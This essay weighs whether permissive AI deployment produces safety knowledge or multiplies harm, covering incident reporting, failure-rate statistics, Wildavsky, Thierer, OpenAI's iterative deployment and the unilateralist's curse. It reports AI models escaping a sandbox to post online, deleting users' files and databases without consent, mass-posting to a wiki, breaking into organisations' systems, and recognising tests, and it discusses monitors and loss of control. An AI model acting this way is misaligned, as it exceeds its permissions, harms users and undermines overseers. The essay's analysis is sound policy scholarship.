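# Whether varied, lightly regulated AI deployment produces safety knowledge or multiplies risk

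## What is in dispute and how deployment produces knowledge

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model built to work unattended for long periods, and the model found a way out of its sealed-off computing environment to post results on a public website. The company's pre-release tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and it paused access while it built new tests and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

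AI systems now answer the public's questions, write software, drive taxis and assist in hospitals, under rules that seldom require approval before use begins. The dispute is whether this varied use produces safety knowledge that no laboratory would find, or mainly multiplies harm. The OpenAI episode doesn't settle it, because although use exposed the failure, that use was small, closely watched and easy to stop. Many AI products are released very differently.

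### Terms, and a scale of regulation

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use by people outside the team that built it. OpenAI's trial counts as deployment, though all the users worked for the company and the escape happened while the model was attempting a public benchmark, so testing and use can be hard to separate. A deployment setting is the users, task, place, tools and surrounding rules in which a deployed system works. A language model that helps with homework on a phone and also processes claims inside an insurer's database works in two settings, and it may fail in only one of them.

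An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did, though definitions vary. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was reported to have deleted users' files and whole databases without consent. These reports met the OECD's stricter definition, and the OECD lists them as an incident in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The escape described above would probably not qualify, since OpenAI described no injury or damage from it. Excluding such events makes it harder to learn from them, and a near miss can carry the same information as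 an accident with far less harm. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Regulation of deployment runs along a scale. At the lowest level, the developer has no duties specific to AI. It can release a product when it likes and is liable for the results, if at all, under general law. At the next level, the developer still needs no permission to release but must report serious incidents to an authority, as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require in different forms. A stricter regime requires a permit, which might limit the number of users or the places of operation, and which the authority can suspend. The strictest regime requires approval before use, as for new medicines, where the maker must produce evidence of safety before ordinary sale begins. "Lightly regulated" describes the lower end of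 the scale, where nobody has to approve a system in advance and developers have few duties to monitor, report or stop. The scale ranks only legal duties, and a developer with none may still monitor its product closely.

### From failure to lesson

Safety-relevant knowledge covers the types of failure a system has, how often each type occurs, what causes it, and whether a given safeguard works. A company can know some of these things without knowing the others. For example, it can know that its chatbot sometimes invents facts but not how often, or know the precise rate but not the cause.

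Learning from a failure takes five steps: the failure happens, someone notices it, someone traces the cause, the people who can act find out, and they make a fix and check it. Deployment by itself supplies only the first. More users in more settings will produce more failures, but the other four steps take staff, records and money that a release does not provide.

AI failures can be hard to notice because a failing system often returns a fluent, plausible answer instead of an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) draws on 36 publicly documented AI incidents. In 19 of them no monitoring alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. These silent failures included all five faults in how a system was being evaluated, which took a median of 720 hours, or a month, to detect, but none of the four infrastructure faults. The sample is small and leaves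 out failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher. People catch some of the failures that automated monitoring misses. For example, users' complaints about flattery helped push OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

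Tracing the cause of a failure depends on which records the operator kept. Investigators need the technical record (what users asked, what the system did, which permissions changed) and the organisational one, such as who altered the design and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks through many actions, so the final output may look fine even when there is a fault somewhere in the sequence that led to it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends matching each user's report with the full log of the agent's steps. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model, where individual actions could look acceptable and only the sequence revealed what the model was working towards. Keeping such logs also creates a privacy risk, since they contain a lot of users' private data.

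After a problem is noticed, word of it has to reach someone able to act, who may work for a different company. In September 2026 outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting them. Until the researchers published their report, other developers running similar agents had little chance of learning whatever OpenAI had learned in private.

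The last step is the easiest to skip, and OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is a fairly complete example. The company turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models followed earlier instructions less reliably as sessions grew long, and trained the model to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This check is useful but limited, because the set was small, OpenAI did the grading, and, as the company notes, a replayed model does not always attempt the same misbehaviour again. OpenAI also said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but it did not say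 how many sessions there were in that time, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is.

### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate after a run of trials without a failure. If the system fails with unknown probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

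A run of 100,000 clean conversations therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.003% on the failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the same figure in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. A product that handles ten million conversations a day could stay within that bound and still fail 300 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean conversations. Few test teams can stage that many realistic conversations, but a popular chatbot handles that many quickly, so the arithmetic supports the argument for learning from wide use.

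The calculation assumes, however, that any failure would have been noticed. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, and a thousand near-copies of one request provide much less evidence than a thousand different ones.

The bound holds only for the settings sampled. The bound for all 100,000 clean conversations is 0.003%, but if only 100 of them took place on hospital wards, the bound for the wards is 3%. Sheahan and Carroll ran into this problem with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared the failure rates with those in actual ChatGPT traffic. The old chats predicted the real rates of ordinary conversational failures surprisingly well, but prediction errors for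 the six categories most closely tied to agents' work were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little work of that sort, so more of the same chats would probably not have helped.

Tests before release have a similar mismatch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most of these tests provide limited evidence about how often a failure will occur in use, because they cover too few situations and do not represent real use. Models can also generally recognise them as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

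Variety affects the types of failure as well as their rates, so it is useful to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type. Ecologists face the same question about undiscovered species, and a classic estimate from 1953 is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 100 sessions out of 1,000 each show a failure type found in no other session, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 10%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version that lets a developer check the estimate after every session and stop when it is low enough. In a trial on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, an AI judge described the failures, and grouping similar descriptions gave 538 categories, though a coarser grouping would give fewer. Roughly 15% of sessions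 contained a failure, or fewer than one and a half failures per category, so most types appeared only once or twice. The chance of meeting a new type fell slowly, from about 15% to under 10%, and the method needed some 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it was below 10%.

That guarantee also requires the sampled tasks to match real use, or to differ from it in a known way. It counts all failures equally, whether a clumsy edit or a deleted database. Li and colleagues point out that if the harm an event could do has no upper limit, sampling cannot bound the expected harm from events too rare to appear in the sample. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety from the gravest risks, however varied the settings.

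### Collingridge's dilemma

Evidence of this kind takes time to gather, and meanwhile the technology spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. As Croy retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the car's design and use were still easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now obvious, but too much else depends on the car for change to be easy.

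To keep control possible, Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the damage is small and soon repaired. Croy objects that this flexibility is itself expensive, and that the expense is as hard to predict early on as the harms are. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have budgeted to monitor it. Croy advises pursuing varied paths early on, since nobody can yet tell which is best. This is close to the case for varied AI deployment, but Croy adds the condition that some of the paths must be easy to correct.

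The dilemma has proved less disabling in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives the example of civil aviation. Serious failures there are rare and complicated, but competent organisations run highly standardised equipment, and monitoring and the sharing of lessons are built into the system. Aviation thus has institutions for the later steps that deployment alone does not supply. The article places AI among the harder cases, technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many activities with different risks, so rules for the whole category easily miss the danger.

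Supporters of permissive deployment would allow use by default and correct problems as they appear, because they think varied real use exposes failures that no laboratory would find. Opponents argue that wide deployment spreads harm faster than anyone learns from it. Advocates of supervised experimentation also want real use, but with limits on its scale, duration or users, and with duties to measure, report and stop.

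## The case for permissive deployment

Supporters of permissive deployment argue that varied use exposes hidden failures. Their case also depends on the claims that most failures do limited damage and that somebody will have both the means and the motive to repair it. They add that requiring permission would reduce the number of trials and delay benefits, including improvements in safety.

### Trial and error

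Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its classic form in *Searching for Safety* (1988), long before modern AI. He compared anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, repeats his example from medicine, in which banning a drug until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

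Anticipation requires a lot of knowledge. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, a regulator has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and whether there is an effective remedy. Resilience depends less on foresight and more on general resources, such as money, knowledge and capable organisations, that people can use on problems nobody planned for. Wildavsky compared two earthquakes. One killed few people in Los Angeles in 1971, while a slightly weaker one the next year killed far more in Managua, a much poorer city.

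People who try fewer new things make fewer new mistakes, but they also have fewer mistakes to learn from, so errors in current practice stay uncorrected. Wildavsky used the term "trial without error" for the policy of forbidding a trial until someone can guarantee its result. He thought nobody could follow it consistently, because a person who must know the outcome before acting can't act at all. The policy also prolongs the harm from existing hazards by delaying their possible replacements.

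Wildavsky went further and argued that a whole system stays safe only if its parts are free to take risks. When one firm's product fails, its rivals can see the failure and avoid repeating it, and customers can switch. He added the condition that each part must fail independently of its backups. Many AI products run on the same few models, so they may not meet this condition.

Wildavsky also accepted that anticipation is sometimes better. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred it when people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, Wildavsky wanted more resilience. He advised sampling the unknown "in small doses", which is hard to reconcile with releasing a product to millions of people at once.

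Short agreed that much vital knowledge comes only from use, but thought Wildavsky undervalued deliberate monitoring. Many hazards that seemed new were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and extensive public health monitoring might never have happened without active governments. Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a company can profit from trying something without looking very hard for what went wrong.

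### Permissionless innovation

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer applies similar reasoning to AI. His default is "permissionless innovation", under which people may generally try new technologies and business models without asking first. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a product is safe before offering it.

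Thierer objects to precaution partly because he thinks regulators will forbid harmless things. He also argues that rules written in advance miss harms that nobody foresaw, so the same rule can be both too strict and too lax. Such rules also become outdated. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. Developers revise AI systems constantly, and a rule that suits one version may not suit the next.

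Instead of prior approval, he relies mostly on remedies that apply after harm: lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law. He adds "soft law", meaning guidance and standards without legal force.

Thierer would still allow the strictest advance controls where the potential harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or a direct threat to life and limb. He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may, but he says the vast majority of AI technologies do not.

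How permissive this is depends on how one reads the list. If any single item is enough, a direct threat to life and limb would cover driverless taxis and a fair amount of hospital software. The burden of proof matters even more, because Thierer expects critics to demonstrate a risk through a proper cost-benefit analysis before the state restricts a product. Yet his main argument for the default is that people often cannot identify risks before use. Under this test, the state would not restrict a product for an irreversible harm that nobody can demonstrate in advance, even though remedies after the fact are least useful for that kind of harm.

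### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI practises a version of this idea that it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches what people do with it, and uses the results to improve the safeguards and the next system. In June 2020 it began giving outside developers access to its language models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes several things the company learned over the next two years.

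OpenAI's early rules for users concentrated on the dangers it had predicted, such as misleading political content and malicious software. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because past influence operations had relied on long articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on violations. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It also found that academic benchmarks often missed the misuse it was seeing. Some were multiple-choice tests, for example, though customers were using the model to write.

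Research alone would probably not have revealed how common each kind of misuse was, so this is good evidence that deployment produces safety knowledge. But the conditions of deployment matter. GPT-3 began as a private trial. OpenAI reviewed what customers intended to build, limited how much they could generate, and kept a waiting list until it felt better able to detect misuse. Customers needed OpenAI's approval, although no regulator had to approve the product. OpenAI believed these controls had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but said it was not recommending its method to every developer or for every system.

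The doctrine also depends on a forecast that AI will improve gradually. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people and institutions could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained the reasoning more fully. If powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, developers can learn little about it from today's systems and should practice by treating those systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it took this approach when it first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first author of the 2022 account, praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting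 its history.

Learning from the current system helps only if the lessons carry over to the next. In 2025, OpenAI called insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It also foresaw models too risky for general release. It said it might test these in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies they had developed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out. He extended it into a wider strategy of resilience, in which society prepares for each new level of AI capability, for example by developing countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He added that OpenAI had other safety strategies too, and might sometimes have to give up some user empowerment for more resilience. After problems with its long-running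 model that summer, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. It still considered such tests essential, and wanted developers to combine them with limited, monitored use and the ability to roll back a release.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for more proof of safety before release. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution", voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety standards for continued development. Altman wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to how companies develop them, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Late that month OpenAI halted the rollout of an advanced model over its researchers' safety concerns. It was still learning from release, however, and the next day it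 presented a line of always-on AI agents for the public, as reported in CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

Altman defended the doctrine again in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He described the break-ins as lessons and argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and alleges that the company failed to contain experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. If the state is right, the lesson came from poor containment during development and offers little evidence about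 the value of releasing products.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. For the strongest models, this amounts to anticipating risks in advance. OpenAI's practice is therefore good evidence for the value of real use, but by late 2026 the company was no longer arguing for permissive rules for all models.

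### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case for resilience that relies less on the developer. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In their view, it may transform society but remains a tool that people can control. They separate progress in AI methods, which can be sudden, from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around them.

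If AI spreads at a similar pace, there is time to find mistakes and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers struggle to identify many risks before deployment, including some that look obvious afterwards. The makers of the early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

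They would therefore put most defences against misuse downstream of the model, close to where the harm would happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. They also favour competition among developers and a variety of regulators, so that a mistake by one company or agency does not affect everyone. They think restricting advanced AI to a few approved firms would create single points of failure.

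This is an argument against drastic controls on who may build AI, but it is compatible with a good deal of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reporting and transparency because they consider reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They say governments must regulate new uses where the consequences are serious, and they approve of the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading probably contributed to. They would also change their approach if AI stopped developing like a normal technology.

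People disagree about whether rapid progress in AI capability has stopped. Pachocki expects capability to jump at least as much in the next few years as it has since 2023, with AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better methods do not by themselves change hospitals or law firms. But regulation causes much of the slowness they observe. They explain that AI has spread slowly in safety-critical work, often because authorities such as the US Food and Drug Administration supervise it. Relaxing those rules might remove some of the time for learning that their argument relies on.

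### Open models and the cost of delay

Permissive rules also let developers publish a model's weights, which supporters count as a gain for safety research. Researchers who use a model through a company's interface see only what the company lets them see, and the company may change or withdraw the model during a study. With an open-weight model, they can examine its internal activity, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on the same version. Some methods that developers find promising require this access. Pachocki, for instance, sees great value in training monitors that read a model's internals directly, which outsiders cannot try on a model available only as a chatbot.

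Downloadable models also make research more independent, because researchers can study them without the developer's permission. In 2022 OpenAI offered subsidised access to researchers working on bias and misuse, but they had to apply to the company whose product they wanted to examine. However, anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards without permission, and OpenAI advises anyone sharing weights to consider how a malicious party could modify them.

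The harm from delaying a product is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it would have helped. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 50 lives a year if it is sound, and a review before release takes two years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the tool has a hidden fault that would make it harmful, and that the review would certainly find the fault. There is a 90% chance that the tool is sound and the review delays it at a loss of 100 lives, so the expected loss is 90 lives. The review is worth it only if a faulty tool would kill more than 900 people before anyone withdrew it, since 10% of 900 is 90.

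With good monitoring, somebody would probably withdraw the tool long before that, so early release would be the better choice. That could easily change if doctors could not see the fault. The length of the review matters just as much. A two-month review would be worthwhile if the faulty tool would kill more than 75 people. The economist Joshua Gans has studied the same trade-off in a formal model.

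Delay can also postpone protection against AI itself. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders need them to secure critical computer systems before attackers with similar models break in. He adds that the argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### From learning by use to light regulation

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is enough to show that developers learn about a model's safety from its use. The claim that light regulation is the best way to gain this knowledge needs separate evidence, and there is much less of it.

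Requiring approval delays or prevents a trial, while requiring companies to report incidents lets the trial go ahead and shares its results with others. Wildavsky's point about uncorrected error therefore counts against requiring approval but, if anything, supports reporting, because an error that one company keeps to itself remains uncorrected everywhere else. Thierer would point out that compliance costs money and keeps small firms out, which means fewer and less varied trials. This is a fair concern about detailed rules, but it seems weaker against requiring a short report after a serious failure, especially if small firms face lighter duties.

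A proper test would compare similar AI systems under different rules and count both the harm done and the faults that people found and fixed. Advocates of permissive deployment mostly offer other kinds of evidence. Thierer cites J. Storrs Hall's history of nuclear power and advanced aviation, in which regulation stopped engineers from learning by experience, but he uses it mainly to show which innovations society lost, and that is a poor measure of lost safety. OpenAI built its record while choosing to restrict and monitor its customers. A competitor that released a similar model and kept no records would have run the same risks and learned little.

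Competition may discourage firms from monitoring their systems. OpenAI said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. OpenAI is a leading practitioner of learning by release, so its request for common rules makes it difficult to argue that this learning will happen just as well without them.

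### Did users agree to be test subjects?

Critics also object that this approach treats users as subjects in an experiment they never agreed to join. Volunteers in a medical trial hear about the known risks and can refuse or leave at any time, whereas chatbot users have usually accepted terms of service without reading them. Short made a related complaint about Wildavsky, who added up society's benefits and harms but said little about who would bear them. Short thought vague future benefits were unlikely to reassure people who might be hurt by others' errors.

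Defenders of permissive deployment can reply that every policy imposes risks on people who did not choose them. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed medical tool never agreed to the delay. People also discover some of the faults of any new product after they buy it. An adult who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, and someone it injures may be able to sue. If every software update required the kind of consent that medical researchers obtain, many useful and nearly harmless experiments would never happen.

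This is a reasonable answer for an informed adult using a product with modest risks. It is weaker when the company knows about a danger and the user does not, because choosing a product does not mean accepting risks the seller kept private, and lightly regulated sellers have few duties to disclose them. It fails for people who made no choice, such as a patient whose hospital installed the software or a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi. They would have to rely on compensation, and Short observed that injury law had been poor at deterring companies from harms that appear years later and at compensating victims in proportion. Defenders could meet much of the objection by supporting rules that make companies disclose known failures and insure against injuries to bystanders. Neither rule would require anyone to get permission before release.

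## The case that wide deployment multiplies risk

Critics of permissive deployment offer five independent arguments that harm grows faster than learning. They can still accept that OpenAI learned a great deal from GPT-3's users.

### Harm keeps growing after the lesson

Suppose a chatbot fails harmfully once in every 10,000 uses. By the rule of three, there is a 95% chance that the failure will appear at least once in the first 30,000 or so uses, which will produce about three harmful events on average. A million uses will produce about 100, and the last 97 will add much less knowledge than the first three. Harm keeps rising in proportion to use even after the failure has almost certainly been seen.

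Later failures make the estimated failure rate more precise. Three failures in 30,000 uses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000, whereas 100 failures in a million uses narrow the range to between 0.8 and 1.2. That precision would help an insurer, or an engineer checking whether a fix had halved the rate. But it is hard to see how it could justify 97 more injuries when the developer could have started repairs after the third failure.

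Popular products make the problem worse. A product with ten million uses a day passes 30,000 uses in under five minutes and has 1,000 of these failures daily. If the company takes a month to notice the problem, trace it and release a fix, the failure will cause about 30,000 harmful events. A product with 10,000 uses a day would probably show the same failure within three days, and would cause about 30 harmful events in a month, a thousandth as many.

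Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers to humanity, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public". He warned that gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it (Beatrice Nolan, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Fortune, 2025).

Defenders of wide use can reply that each new setting can hold new failures, so a million varied uses can teach more than a million repetitions of one experiment. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that medical AI may give very different results in different hospitals, depending on how each one uses it. Tobey, Carr and colleagues point out in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (2026) that the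 EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as a typical limited-risk system, and then many people turned out to be using them as therapists. If 100 settings each hide a different failure with a rate of one in 10,000, each setting needs its own 30,000 uses to reveal it. The total is three million uses and about 300 harmful events, but the first few events in every setting teach something new. Li and colleagues' trial with coding agents supports this reply, since new types of failure were still appearing after thousands of sessions.

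The reply justifies variety much more than it justifies volume. Once a setting has had its 30,000 uses, further use there adds mostly harm. Settings also differ in how well they can catch a mistake. Ludovic Terren's *Beyond Safe Models* (2025) compares a multinational that has in-house lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that bought its AI tool off the shelf. The small platform may well have new kinds of failure, but it may have nobody who would notice them.

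### More actors, more chances of disaster

Suppose 1,000 organisations deploy a powerful system, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, even though each organisation's own risk is small.

If 1,000 organisations each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%. If every disaster would come from one shared fault, that probability drops to 0.1%, but all 1,000 disasters would happen together. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases. The 63% depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%. If each organisation's independent risk were 0.001%, the combined risk would be about 1%.

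This calculation treats all deployers as equally careful, although the least worried are likely to act first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one actor can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose N developers could each release a system whose true value to the world, V, is negative. Each developer cares only about the common good, estimates V with an independent random error, and releases the system if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of wrongly estimating V as positive, the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

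If V is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four developers, the chance of a release is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and is probably the one who made the largest error. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

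Since nobody in the model is selfish, better motives would not solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, voting, or deferring to an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next February could agree on guidelines. Voluntary rules are weaker because the most optimistic developer can ignore them. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the US government's voluntary review of advanced models has this weakness, since it cannot bind a reckless laboratory or one that stops cooperating. The number of actors may also grow. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen expects advancing technology to give individuals and small groups ever more power to do damage.

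Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have led to better outcomes in the past, because much important progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it.

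*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives another response, that actors who know they are fallible will be more cautious. The original model also supports this conclusion. In one version, each of four developers should act only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. But this protects everyone only if the most confident developer also follows the rule.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong argues that institutions often catch such errors later. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if computer screening suggests side effects, because many later stages of testing would look for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme harms, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to involve all three. His reply therefore gives little support to light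 regulation, under which those later stages may not exist.

The curse can also apply to regulators. If any one of several agencies can block a release, the most pessimistic agency decides, and society loses too many useful products.

### Harm to outsiders

A company deciding when to release a product looks mainly at its own gains and losses. Suppose skipping three months of testing is worth $10 million to the company and causes $30 million in expected harm to other people. If the company would pay for only $5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it gains $5 million by launching early, while society loses $20 million, assuming nobody else benefits. Economists call the harm the company doesn't pay for an externality, and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman include it in a formal model of how fast to adopt a risky technology.

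Terren argues that such harm can come from an AI system that works as its owner intended. Social media companies built recommender systems to hold people's attention, and these systems also amplified polarisation and misinformation. The companies earned money from the attention, while other people suffered much of the harm. Cohen warns that people overlook ethical problems more easily when companies race each other, or when a start-up races to launch before its money runs out.

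AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to iterative deployment in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He thinks OpenAI, like every other company, releases models primarily for business reasons, and that it is essentially a coincidence that the safety case also supports release for now. He also argues that OpenAI considers too few of a release's effects. He thinks ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of spending on AI and to help turn OpenAI into a product company. A release can also help competitors copy a model and make quick releases normal across the industry, and courts are unlikely to hold OpenAI liable for speeding up its rivals.

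Supporters of permissive deployment would rely on liability. If the company in the example had to pay for all $30 million of harm, it would finish the tests. An analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* (2026) would make companies directly responsible for damage and require them to buy insurance from independent insurers, who would assess each model's safety. Members of both parties in the US Senate are discussing a legal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026).

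Liability should work fairly well when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, since the victim, the cause and the company are easy to identify. It works badly for political polarisation, where nobody can prove one product's share of the damage. It also weakens as harms grow, because a company worth $1 billion can lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, but insurers have no past claims from which to price an unprecedented catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests laws that shape which lawsuits people can bring over imminent as well as actual harm. Courts could then at least act before damages bankrupt the company.

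### When the first error is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably end in human extinction. According to Steven Adler's review of the book, they believe trial and error could solve the technical problem of controlling one if humanity had enough attempts. Some pioneers of flight died in their machines and others designed better ones, but if a superintelligence escaped control, there might be nobody left to improve the design.

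This argument doesn't apply to every irreversible harm. Nobody can undo a patient's death, but the hospital can still correct its software and protect the next patient. Trial and error fails completely only when the error destroys people's ability to correct it, or when the damage is so large that no lesson could justify it.

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions. But he thinks deploying a system makes little sense as a way to resolve serious doubts about its safety, especially if nobody can withdraw it. He would let companies move much faster with models they can switch off than with models they publish for anyone to download. He also insists that developers should use deployment partly to work out when to stop.

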